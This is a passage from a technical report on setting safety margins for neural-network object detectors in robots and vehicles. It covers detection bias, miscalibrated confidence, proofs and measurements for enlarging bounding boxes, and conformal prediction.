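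Evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Li and colleagues found that their eight detectors missed an average of 30.15% of people with light skin and 29.71% of people with dark skin, though three of the detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports similar results for a newer detector, YOLO11, which detected darker-skinned people slightly more often but showed no significant bias overall. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. Engineers should probably check skin tone together with lighting rather than rely on these averages.

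Clothing produced some of the largest differences. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes track tests of automatic braking in three 2023 cars. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing its path in the dark. The Subaru avoided a collision in all but one run. The other two cars reduced their speed by the following averages, using low beams:

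| Car and added light | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, whose pattern resembles the one on road workers' clothing. The Honda also braked less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, so more light did not always help. The tests covered the whole braking system, so they do not show whether a network, a sensor or the braking logic was at fault, and IIHS says the cause is unclear. Still, testing only with black clothing under good light would not have revealed the failure with the strips.

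Newer cars do better on average. The American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found that four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years avoided 60% of collisions at night, compared with none in the association's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing did not worsen the results by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. This is a serious failure for people who wear such clothing at work, and it is not visible in the improved average.

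### Capping the ratio between groups

Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a kind of safety factor for differences between groups. The risk of harm to members of a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else:

R_protected / R_others ≤ 5/4.

The limit comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law. R should be the average harm per member of the group, but the printed formula adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the formula were used as printed, almost any small group would pass. In the data from Li and colleagues, the children account for about one eighteenth as many missed detections as the adults because there are so few of them.

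With miss rates as the measure of risk, all eight of those detectors exceed the cap for children. The ratio is lowest for CSP, at 1.34, and highest for Cascade R-CNN, at 5.19. Yet CSP is much worse for both groups. It misses 50% of children and 38% of adults, compared with 27% and 5% for Cascade R-CNN. A cap on the ratio can reveal a problem that the average hides, but a robot also needs a limit on the risk to each group.

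### High accuracy with almost every failure missed

Averages are especially misleading when the important cases are rare. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, asked eleven vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to label robot failures. Each model received two camera views of a simulated robot arm and an instruction to avoid certain objects. The case was a failure if any of those objects had moved, tilted, toppled or spilled. Tabbara and colleagues used 250 failures and 250 safe cases, and the results included these:

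| Model | Correct on safe cases | Correct on failures | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.952 | 0.564 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.912 | 0.528 | 0.720 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 0.356 | 0.856 | 0.606 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.508 |

RoboBrain2.5-8B labelled every safe case correctly but recognised only 4 of the 250 failures. Two other models recognised none. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best model overall, missed more than 40% of the failures. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that such models might help label training data but are not yet reliable enough to decide what counts as a failure while a robot is running.

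The test made the problem easy to see because half the cases were failures. If only 1% were failures and each model did as well on each type of case as before, RoboBrain2.5-8B would be right 99.0% of the time and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 only 94.8%. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would then pick RoboBrain2.5-8B, which misses nearly every failure. Engineers therefore need separate figures for failures and safe cases, as they do for missed danger and unnecessary stops.

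### Confidence scores are not probabilities

A network that recognised its own weak estimates would help a great deal, because the robot could use a larger margin for those alone. Most classifiers do report a confidence for each answer. They usually calculate it with the *softmax* function, which turns a raw score z for each category into a number between 0 and 1:

confidence in category i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

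Suppose a network knows the categories "person", "cart" and "shelf" and gives them raw scores of 5, 1 and 1. Its softmax confidence in "person" is then about 0.96. The three confidences add up to 1 even if the object is a ladder. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason not to read softmax values as probabilities of being correct, and adds that the confidences of deep networks are typically poorly calibrated. A network is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.90, and *overconfident* if it is right less often.

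The same fault can occur in distance estimates. Some networks report a standard deviation, σ, with each estimate. If the true σ is 0.10 m but the network reports 0.05 m, a margin of twice the reported σ is only 0.10 m. With no bias, that margin fails about 16% of the time instead of 2.3%.

Engineers can partly correct overconfidence, for example by *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled data. A constant of 2 lowers the confidence in "person" from 0.96 to 0.79. The method takes little work because only the constant has to be fitted, but it doesn't change which category has the highest score, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. Abrecht and colleagues also caution that calibration gets worse on inputs unlike the training data, which is when the robot most needs a reliable warning.

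Calibration is also an average. Suppose 95% of the cases to which a network assigns a confidence of 0.90 involve adults and 5% involve children. The network would still be calibrated overall if it were right for 92.6% of the adults and only 40% of the children. A robot that set its margin from the confidence score would use the same margin for both groups.

### Average case and worst case

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, compares a leading network's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly required of safety-critical systems. The network's error rate of 3% is 30 million times higher, although newer networks may score higher on the test and an error rate per image is not the same as a failure rate per hour. The committee says that existing machine-learning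 methods alone cannot close the gap.

Machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, according to Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). Safety engineers, by contrast, worry about the worst case, particularly where a mistake could mean hitting someone.

The focus on averages begins in training. A training program normally adjusts a network to minimise its average loss, a number that measures how wrong each answer is:

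average loss = (1/m) Σ L(prediction_i, truth_i),

where m is the number of examples. A situation that occurs in one image out of 10,000 has only a ten-thousandth of the weight, however dangerous it is. Common loss functions also ignore the consequences of a mistake. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, yet a standard loss function makes no such distinction. Many tests have the same weakness, because they count a distant pedestrian as heavily as one directly in front of the vehicle.

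Engineers can give dangerous examples more weight, but only if they know which ones are dangerous. Varshney and Alemzadeh also argue that an average describes a very large number of cases, while a robot in use meets a limited number. The harm the robot causes can therefore be much greater than engineers would expect from the average, even if the average is correct.

Repeated observations help less than the average miss rate suggests. Suppose a network misses 24% of people and a worker appears in ten successive images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be about 6 in 10 million. But if the network misses her because of her clothing, it will probably miss her in every image, and the chance of missing a worker in all ten is closer to the share of workers who wear such clothing.

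The National Academies committee therefore calls for learned components that maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate. Frueh also quotes George Pappas, who chaired the committee, as saying that safety engineers restrict those conditions to achieve the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. A worst-case margin needs such a restriction because, across every scene a camera might record, the worst error is a missed detection, and no distance is large enough to cover it.

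## Enlarging detected objects to cover the worst error

For a perception network, the closest equivalent of a structural safety factor is a factor k that multiplies the width and height of every predicted bounding box while keeping its centre fixed. The planner keeps the robot out of the enlarged box, which contains the entire real object if k is large enough, but choosing k is difficult.

### A factor measured from examples

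Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, chose the enlargement factor by measurement. They call the detection of a pedestrian safe if the predicted box contains the whole label, the box marked around the pedestrian in the training data. IoU is a poor guide to this because a predicted box with an IoU above 0.5 can still leave out part of the pedestrian, which a planner may treat as free space. A vehicle that stays out of a much larger box containing the whole pedestrian cannot hit them, even though that box can have an IoU below 0.5.

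For each predicted box in the training images, engineers calculate how much it must grow to contain its label. In the paper's illustration, three boxes need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0, and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The engineers keep the largest factor for each dimension, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. A small program placed after the network then enlarges every new box by those factors, so the network doesn't need to be retrained.

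Cheng and colleagues also wrote the safety argument as logical formulas and checked it with theorem-proving software. Their first version had two premises: the training images represent the conditions of use, and the enlarged boxes contain every label in those images. These did not prove that the boxes would contain real pedestrians. The proof also needed the premise that each label contains the whole pedestrian, because if a label cuts off an outstretched arm, the enlarged box may cut it off too. A new image could always require a larger factor than any so far, so the repaired argument still has to assume that the network behaves in use exactly as it did on the training images. Cheng and colleagues describe this condition as extremely strong.

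### A factor proved from the IoU

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measurement with a proof. Suppose that every predicted box has an IoU of at least α with the true box, and that the sides of both boxes are parallel to the edges of the image. Then the factor

k = (2 − α)/α

is always enough, and no smaller factor is enough in every case. The proof has four steps.

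1. The shared area is at least α times the total area, and the total area is at least as large as the true box. The true box therefore has at most 1/α times the shared area.
2. The shared area is a rectangle inside the true box. The true box is therefore at least as wide and as high as this rectangle. The ratio of the widths times the ratio of the heights is at most 1/α, so neither ratio can exceed 1/α.
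3. Let x be the width of the shared rectangle. The true box is then at most x/α wide. In the worst case the two line up on one side, and the whole difference, x/α − x, lies on the other. To reach the far edge, the half-width of the shared rectangle must grow from x/2 to x/2 + (x/α − x). Dividing the second by the first gives k = 1 + 2(1/α − 1) = (2 − α)/α. The same holds for the height.
4. The predicted box contains the shared rectangle, and it still does after both grow by the same factor around their own centres. The enlarged prediction therefore contains the enlarged shared rectangle, which contains the true box.

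A smaller factor can fail to cover the whole object. Suppose a car is 200 pixels wide in the image, and the predicted box has the right height but covers only the left 100 pixels, so the IoU is 0.5. The centre of the box is 50 pixels from the car's left edge and 150 pixels from its right edge. To cover the whole car, the half-width has to grow from 50 to 150 pixels, which is the factor of 3 given by the formula. Because the box grows equally on both sides, it also extends 100 pixels beyond the car's left edge, where the prediction was correct.

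Most errors with a given IoU need less enlargement than the theorem requires. In the earlier example, the predicted box for a 2.0 m long pallet truck was the right size but 0.2 m out of place, which gave an IoU of 0.82. Enlarging the box by a factor of 1.2 would cover the truck, but the theorem requires 1.44 because a box that is too short could have the same IoU.

The proof also shows that the width and the height cannot both have their worst error at once, but nobody knows in advance which one will, so the method enlarges both. With α = 0.5, each enlarged box has nine times its original area. Engineers who can accept only a smaller factor k can rearrange the formula to find the IoU they need, α = 2/(1 + k). For example, a factor of 1.5 requires an IoU of at least 0.8.

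### Measured and proved factors compared

Schuster and colleagues compared the two approaches using YOLOv5s, a small object detector, and images from the driving simulator CARLA. In a training set of 820 images, they measured how much the widths of detected cars had to be enlarged. For each α, they included only predictions with an IoU of at least α.

| α | Proved factor | Largest measured | Mean | Mean + 6σ |
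|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

At α = 0.5, the average car needed its box widened by only 8%, whereas the proved factor triples the width of every box to cover cases that seldom occur. But at α = 0.8, one car did need a factor within 4% of the proved one. The measured factors may also be too low for new scenes, because they come from training images.

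The required factors do not follow a bell curve. No box needs a factor below 1, most need barely more than 1, and a few need much more. The last column looks like a reasonable compromise between the mean and the proved factor, but we can't assume that only about one in a billion required factors would be more than six standard deviations above the mean, as they would be on a bell curve.

Without an assumption about the distribution, engineers can use only Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most 1/n² of the values lie n or more standard deviations from the mean. For n = 6 this is 1/36, or 2.78%, so they can guarantee only that at least 97.2% of the values lie within six standard deviations. Suppose that 36 of every 37 boxes needed a factor of 1.055 and the other one needed 1.783. The mean would be 1.075 and the standard deviation 0.118, as in the test at α = 0.5, yet 2.7% of the boxes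 would be six standard deviations above the mean. The 97.2% guarantee also holds only if the measured mean and standard deviation are the true ones.

The test data justify this caution. At α = 0.5, the largest measured factor was about ten standard deviations above the mean, so a factor set at the mean plus six standard deviations would not have covered the worst error in the images used to calculate it. Six standard deviations would also have been too few at every other α in the table except 0.9.

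### Sharing the reserve with the planner

Many planners already keep a fixed distance from every object. Schuster and colleagues subtract this buffer from the enlargement so that the robot doesn't reserve the same space twice. If the planner adds X metres on each side of an object no wider than W, the factor still needed for the width is

k − 2X/W, but never less than 1.

For cars, W has to be the widest that any car can appear. A car looks widest when its diagonal runs across the camera's view. If the largest car under German traffic law is 2.5 m wide and 7.0 m long, W is √(2.5² + 7.0²) = 7.43 m. With a 0.5 m buffer and α = 0.5, the remaining factor is 3 − 1.0/7.43 = 2.87.

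A half-metre buffer therefore replaces only a small part of the enlargement. To avoid enlarging objects at all, the planner would need a buffer of 7.43 m on each side at α = 0.5, or about 0.82 m at α = 0.9. Better detection reduces the total reserve far more than dividing it between enlargement and buffer does. The buffer is more useful for narrow objects. If a warehouse cart had to avoid only people no more than 1 m wide, the same half metre would lower the enlargement factor from 3 to 2. This works only if the planner has not already set aside that half metre for something else, such as a longer stopping distance.

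### Multiplying or adding

Engineers can also enlarge a box by adding a fixed number of pixels to each side, which makes the reserve a safety margin rather than a factor. The two methods treat near and distant objects differently. Suppose a person 0.5 m wide appears 250 pixels wide at a distance of 2 m and 25 pixels wide at 20 m:

| Added on each side | Person at 2 m | Person at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
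| Factor of 1.5 | 62.5 pixels (0.125 m) | 6.25 pixels (0.125 m) |
| Margin of 10 pixels | 10 pixels (0.02 m) | 10 pixels (0.20 m) |

The factor gives this person the same physical reserve at any distance, but it gives larger objects more. A car that appears 7 m wide would gain 1.75 m on each side. The pixel margin adds almost nothing around the nearby person, who is in more immediate danger, and nearly doubles the width of the distant one. The better choice depends on how the network's errors vary with object size. If the network typically misplaces edges by a few pixels whatever the object's size, a factor large enough for small objects will give large ones far more reserve than they need.

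Neither adding pixels nor multiplying by a factor has been consistently better in measurements. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, detected signals in video filmed from French trains and chose margins meant to contain at least 90% of the detected signals. They tested five versions of three detectors. With one margin for all four sides, adding pixels gave smaller boxes for three versions, multiplying did so for one, and the fifth showed no difference. They also mention earlier work on detecting pedestrians from vehicles that preferred a pixel margin, because a factor made the boxes of nearby pedestrians too large to be useful.

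On the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset, multiplying by a factor required less enlargement than adding a pixel margin. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) reports average enlargements of 1.056 and 1.094 respectively. These figures are low because the target was only to cover an average of 95% of each object's area. When 95% of the objects had to be covered completely, the average enlargement rose to 1.58. A robot that must not touch any part of a person needs the stricter target.

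*TriCCOT* (2026) describes another option, correcting each side of the box separately, for a detector of objects in space. The corrections can differ in size and direction, so they can compensate for bias as well as for boxes that are too small, whereas a single factor always enlarges the box on both sides. For the half-covered car, moving only the right edge would give a box 200 pixels wide instead of 300. This saving depends on the bias keeping the same direction in new scenes.

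### Whether the IoU has a floor

With the theorem, engineers have to justify α instead of choosing k. A robot cannot check α while it is running, because calculating the IoU requires the true box. The evidence for α comes from old images, but α has to hold as a lower bound on the IoU for new ones, so using the theorem still requires assuming that the old images represent the new. Schuster and colleagues say that their guarantee, unlike the measured factor, does not depend on how well the training data represent new data, but this is true only of the algebra. The theorem also requires every box to meet the bound, so it is not enough to know that nearly all boxes have an IoU above 0.5.

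In the paper's measurements, the largest factor needed is 4.40 when the IoU floor α is 0.1 and 2.36 when it is 0.2, so at least one car had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2 and needed a factor of 4.40. An engineer who assumed a floor of 0.5 and tripled every box would have left part of that car uncovered. A floor of 0.1 would include the car, but the proved factor would then be 19, and the robot would treat a car 1.8 m wide as an obstacle 34 m wide.

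A minimum IoU can be proved in limited cases. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) starts with an image whose true box is known and allows small changes in noise, brightness or contrast. Existing verification software calculates the range within which each edge of the predicted box must stay. The IoU falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the lowest possible IoU occurs when the edges are at the ends of their ranges. If that value is above 0.5, no permitted change to the image can lower the IoU below 0.5.

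Cohen and colleagues tested this on small networks, using 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 synthetic images of an airport runway. Each proof covers only one known image and slight variations of it, so it does not apply to a different runway, let alone a worker in unfamiliar clothing.

*LipSSD* (2026) states that this kind of verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models and datasets. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the object-detection task used a modified YOLOv2, an old detector, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The task also required proving only that at least one box would still identify the same object with enough confidence, which is weaker than proving a minimum IoU for every box.

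### Distance and the third dimension

Schuster and colleagues proved the theorem for boxes in a flat image and left three dimensions for later work. The proof extends easily to two cuboids with parallel sides. The ratios of their lengths, widths and heights multiply to at most 1/α, so none can exceed 1/α, and the same k is enough. But three-dimensional detectors also estimate which way an object is facing. If the predicted and true boxes face different directions, their overlap is no longer a cuboid and the proof does not apply.

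Applying the factor to distance also takes up a lot of free space. With k = 3, a correctly detected pallet truck 2.0 m long and 1.0 m wide is treated as 6.0 m long and 3.0 m wide. Its near end moves 2.0 m towards a cart approaching along its length, and its enlarged sides may block the aisle.

Enlarging the box only in the image avoids this drawback but does not correct errors in distance. An object 2 m wide and 10 m away looks as wide as one 3 m wide and 15 m away, so a predicted box can cover the object in the image and still be 5 m too far away. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the predicted box to cover the object as seen from the vehicle and also to be no farther away than the object. The box doesn't have to cover the hidden back of the object, because the vehicle would hit the front first. A detector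 could meet both conditions by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move, so Liao and colleagues also keep the usual accuracy measures.

They also turned the two conditions into a score and later compared it with collision rates in simulation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.925 in absolute value between collision rates and a combination of this score with a standard one. The correlation was 0.806 for the standard score alone and 0.699 for mean average precision, the most common accuracy measure for detectors.

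The same paper changes the training so that errors are more likely to fall on the safe side. Its training objective is a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle. With the stronger of two settings, a point 9 m away counts about 1.5 times as much as the object's centre at 10 m. Liao and colleagues added this objective to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the vehicle's path, and tested it on recorded drives. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, and the ordinary IoU fell slightly, from 43.97% to 43.51%. The drop in collisions despite a lower IoU is further evidence that IoU is a poor measure of safety. The method reduces the usual error but does not limit the worst one, so it complements enlargement rather than replacing it.

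### Objects without a box

Like a distance margin, a factor cannot help when the network misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every object has a predicted box that overlaps it. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee for margins that engineers choose from data also holds only for objects that the network detects.

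Measuring the enlargement only on detected objects can make a poor detector look good. In the railway study, a version of YOLOv5m trained further on railway images needed an average enlargement of only 1.33 to cover the signals it detected, while another detector, DiffusionDet, needed 1.53. Andéol and colleagues say YOLOv5m's figure was low because it reported few signals but located those accurately. They then counted missed signals as well, and required that no more than 10% of the signals in an image be left uncovered on average. DiffusionDet now needed an enlargement of 3.22, and YOLOv5m needed 13.06. At that size, a box may cover an undetected signal just because it covers much of the picture. Two other versions could not reach the target with any enlargement because they reported nothing in too many images.

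Raising the confidence cutoff can create the same illusion. It removes the doubtful boxes, so the remaining ones have a higher IoU and the required factor falls, but the robot also detects fewer people. A factor therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of objects missed at the same cutoff. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (2023) sets statistical limits on both missed detections and position errors, and extends them to video. Even with these limits, the planner has no box to avoid when the network misses an object.

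## Setting a margin from calibration data

*Conformal prediction* gives a weaker guarantee than a proved enlargement factor. It uses a network's errors on labelled examples to set a margin that has a stated chance, such as 95%, of covering the next error. Engineers do not need to know how the network works or assume that its errors follow a bell curve.

### The recipe

The labelled examples are the *calibration data*. Engineers must keep them apart from the training data, because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it has learned from. Suppose the engineers have N calibration examples for the warehouse cart and want a margin that fails in at most a share ε of cases. They follow three steps:

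1. Give each example a *score* that measures how wrong the network was. For the cart, this can be the estimated distance to a person minus the true distance, because only overestimates are dangerous.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the margin. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".

With N = 99 and ε = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest error becomes the margin. If that error is 0.42 m, the cart subtracts 0.42 m from every distance the network estimates.

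If nothing distinguishes the next example from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 lowest, in which case it does not exceed the margin. The formula contains N + 1 rather than N because it counts the new error too.

With too few examples, the rank is higher than N. No score has that rank, so the margin is infinite. A finite 95% margin needs at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest error.

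The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the N + 1 examples is equally likely. Independent examples from the same conditions meet this requirement. Successive video frames of one worker violate it, because neighbouring frames contain nearly the same error and the next worker may look different. Instead of using 99 frames of one worker, engineers could take one frame from each of 99 encounters.

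### Guarantees on average and for the data in hand

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Statisticians call this a *marginal* guarantee. But engineers collect one set and use it for every later estimate, and that set may happen to contain few large errors. With N = 99, about one set in 40 gives a margin that covers less than 90% of new cases.

A *dataset-conditional* guarantee applies, with a stated confidence, to the particular calibration set that the engineers have. They obtain it by choosing a higher rank. Suppose they want to be 99% sure that the margin covers at least 95% of new cases. With 99 examples, they have to use the largest error. The margin then falls short only if all 99 examples come from the easiest 95% of cases, which has a probability of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%. With the second-largest error, the chance of falling short would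 be 3.9%, which is more than the 1% they allow.

More data makes the extra assurance cheaper. For a target of 85% and 400 examples, the rank rises only from 341 to about 357.

### A robot that changes what it sees

Adding a margin can make the data used to calculate it unrepresentative. Suppose engineers record the network's errors while a robot drives without a margin, then calculate a margin from those errors. With the margin, the robot keeps further from obstacles, so its camera views them from other distances and angles, where the errors may be larger. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this *closed-loop distribution shift*.

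They solved this by calibrating on the worst error over all positions in a room instead of the errors along one route. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 m square, with one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. The perception network, 3DETR, drew three-dimensional boxes around objects. A room's score was the smallest inflation that made the boxes contain every visible chair from every position. Since they could not check infinitely many positions, they used a fixed set of 2,000 and gave the robot's planner the same set. The guarantee then held for any route the planner chose.

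Each room provides only one score, however many positions it contains, so N was 400 rather than 800,000. Dixit and colleagues aimed for safety in 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence in the calibration set. This required inflating every box by 0.73 m on each side, which turns a chair 0.5 m wide into an obstacle nearly 2 m wide. When they averaged the errors over positions instead, the inflation was only 0.02 m. (An appendix gives 0.75 m and 0.05 m for the simulated trials.) The difference is presumably so large because most views of a chair are easy and a few are very hard.

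The score also accounts for missed detections. If the network misses a chair, the other boxes have to grow until they reach it, and if there are no other boxes, no amount of inflation is enough. The margin stays finite as long as such rooms are rare enough to fall within the permitted 15%, but it does not protect anyone in them.

Dixit and colleagues tested both margins on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with a depth camera, in 30 physical layouts of chairs. With the 0.73 m margin, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With the 0.02 m margin, it mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and collided with a chair in half of them.

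This is good evidence for calibrating on the worst position, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure. Twenty-seven safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The physical layouts also had four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms had, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

A simulated test showed how much the averaged margin depends on the route. The researchers changed one setting of the planner, which made it give more weight to the distance still to go:

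| Margin and planner setting | Trials with an obstacle mistaken for free space | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged, first setting | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged, second setting | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position, first setting | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position, second setting | 2% | 0% |

An engineer who counted collisions only with the second setting might have accepted the averaged margin. Perception was worse with that setting, but the robot happened to avoid the chairs more often.

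### Recovering free space

An inflation of 0.73 m on each side can block a narrow passage. Some of the physical layouts had gaps about 1.8 m wide, which the inflation narrowed to about 0.4 m.

The robot recovers some of the lost space by combining successive detections. If every inflated box contains the chair, the chair must be in the region that all the boxes share. Suppose a chair stands between 3.0 m and 3.5 m along a corridor. From one position, the inflated box runs from 2.17 m to 4.13 m, and from another, it runs from 2.57 m to 4.63 m. The shared region, from 2.57 m to 4.13 m, still contains the chair but is 1.56 m long, compared with about 2 m for each box. In the simulations, a few updates shrank the occupied space considerably.

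This step is safe only because the guarantee covers all the positions in a room together. If each view had its own 95% guarantee, the chance that at least one of ten boxes misses part of the chair could be as high as 50%, and one such box is enough to cut off part of the chair. The obstacles must also stay still, because a person who moves between two detections may be outside the region that the two boxes share. The method therefore suits furniture but not workers, and Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles to later work.

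A better network also needs less inflation, but training and calibration compete for the same data. Dixit and colleagues divided 400 rooms between the two:

| Rooms for further training | Rooms for calibration | Inflation | Trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

None of the three versions had a collision. The network with the most training needed the largest inflation because so few rooms were left for calibration. With 100 scores, 99% confidence in 85% coverage requires using roughly the 94th smallest score, which is close to the largest.

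### Cutoffs and missed detections

The basic recipe sets one number, but an object detector has at least two that matter for safety: the confidence cutoff and the margin around each box. The best margin depends on the cutoff, so engineers cannot simply apply the recipe twice to the same data. The sequential method of Andéol and colleagues instead calculates two slightly different cutoffs. Engineers choose the margin using the higher one, which keeps fewer boxes, then run the detector with the lower one. This preserves the guarantee without a second set of calibration data.

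The method also allows partial errors, such as leaving 10% of an object outside its box. Let L_i be the loss on image i, B the largest possible loss and α the average loss that the engineers will accept. They choose the smallest margin for which

(L_1 + … + L_n + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

B is the loss on the next image, assumed to be as large as possible. If every loss is either 0 or 1, this method gives the same margin as the ranking recipe. With 99 images and α = 0.05, the losses can sum to at most 4, so the margin has to cover at least 95 of the 99 images.

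Andéol and colleagues calibrated a detector called DETR on 2,500 COCO photographs and tested it on 2,500 others. The margin left 5.1% of the objects' area uncovered on average, slightly more than the 5% they allowed. A small excess like this is normal because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. More seriously, their main rules for the cutoff use the number of boxes but not their positions. If an image contains two people and both boxes are on the same person, the count is still correct.

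Engineers can instead measure how often the detector misses an object and calculate what those misses do to the vehicle. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. Their method uses confidence intervals rather than conformal prediction:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals, such as 5 m each, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
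2. Calculate a confidence interval for each detection rate. For example, 90 detections in 100 images give a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%.
3. Widen it, because the rate also changes between the near and far ends of each 5 m. If a curve fitted to all the data rises by 4 percentage points over that distance, the interval becomes 78% to 99%.
4. Use software called a model checker to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the car stops in time, given those ranges.

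The researchers tried this with the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs that began 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The braking system was poor, but the calculated range of safety probabilities agreed with the observed rate for every interval length they tried. The results of a simpler method, which used the detection rates without confidence intervals, never agreed with the observed rate.

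The proof assumes that the fitted curve rises at least as much within each interval as the true detection rate does, which the researchers found to be largely true in their tests. The 181,000 images came from only 500 runs towards the same red car, and successive images are not independent, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow for other vehicles and scenes.

### When a larger margin makes the robot less useful

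A calibrated margin helps only if the rest of the robot can act on it. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) combines a calibrated margin with a *safety filter*, which checks each intended action and changes it if it could lead to harm. The robot draws an ellipse around the sensor readings from each obstacle, and the filter keeps the robot outside the ellipse. Using 5,000 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the researchers calculated that each ellipse had to be 16% longer and wider. In simulation, enlarging the ellipses raised the share of successful trips from 90.7% to 96.1%. The researchers used artificial sensor noise and did not test a neural network.

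Sometimes no action satisfies the filter. Dong and colleagues added a rule that steers the robot away from such situations, and without it only 94.6% of trips succeeded.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with a small simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. Its network assigns each camera image to one of 15 combinations of position and heading. After calibration, the system produces a set of combinations, rather than a single one, that contains the true combination with a stated probability. The robot may take only actions that are safe for every combination in the set, and if no such action exists, it is stuck.

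Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot leave the taxiway less often, but it also got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, it completed its task more often than a robot that used only the network's single best answer, but at the higher levels it completed the task less often. Getting stuck is acceptable for a cart that can wait for help, but much less so for a vehicle in traffic.

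The robot's safety also remains unproven because the calibration data came from a robot without these restrictions, which creates a closed-loop distribution shift. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calibrating, running the restricted robot to collect new data, and calibrating again. They have not shown that the process ends in a valid guarantee.

### Separate margins for separate groups

A calibrated margin can still fail for a whole group, such as wheelchair users. The usual remedy, called *group-wise* or *Mondrian* conformal prediction, is to sort the calibration data into groups and calibrate a separate margin for each.

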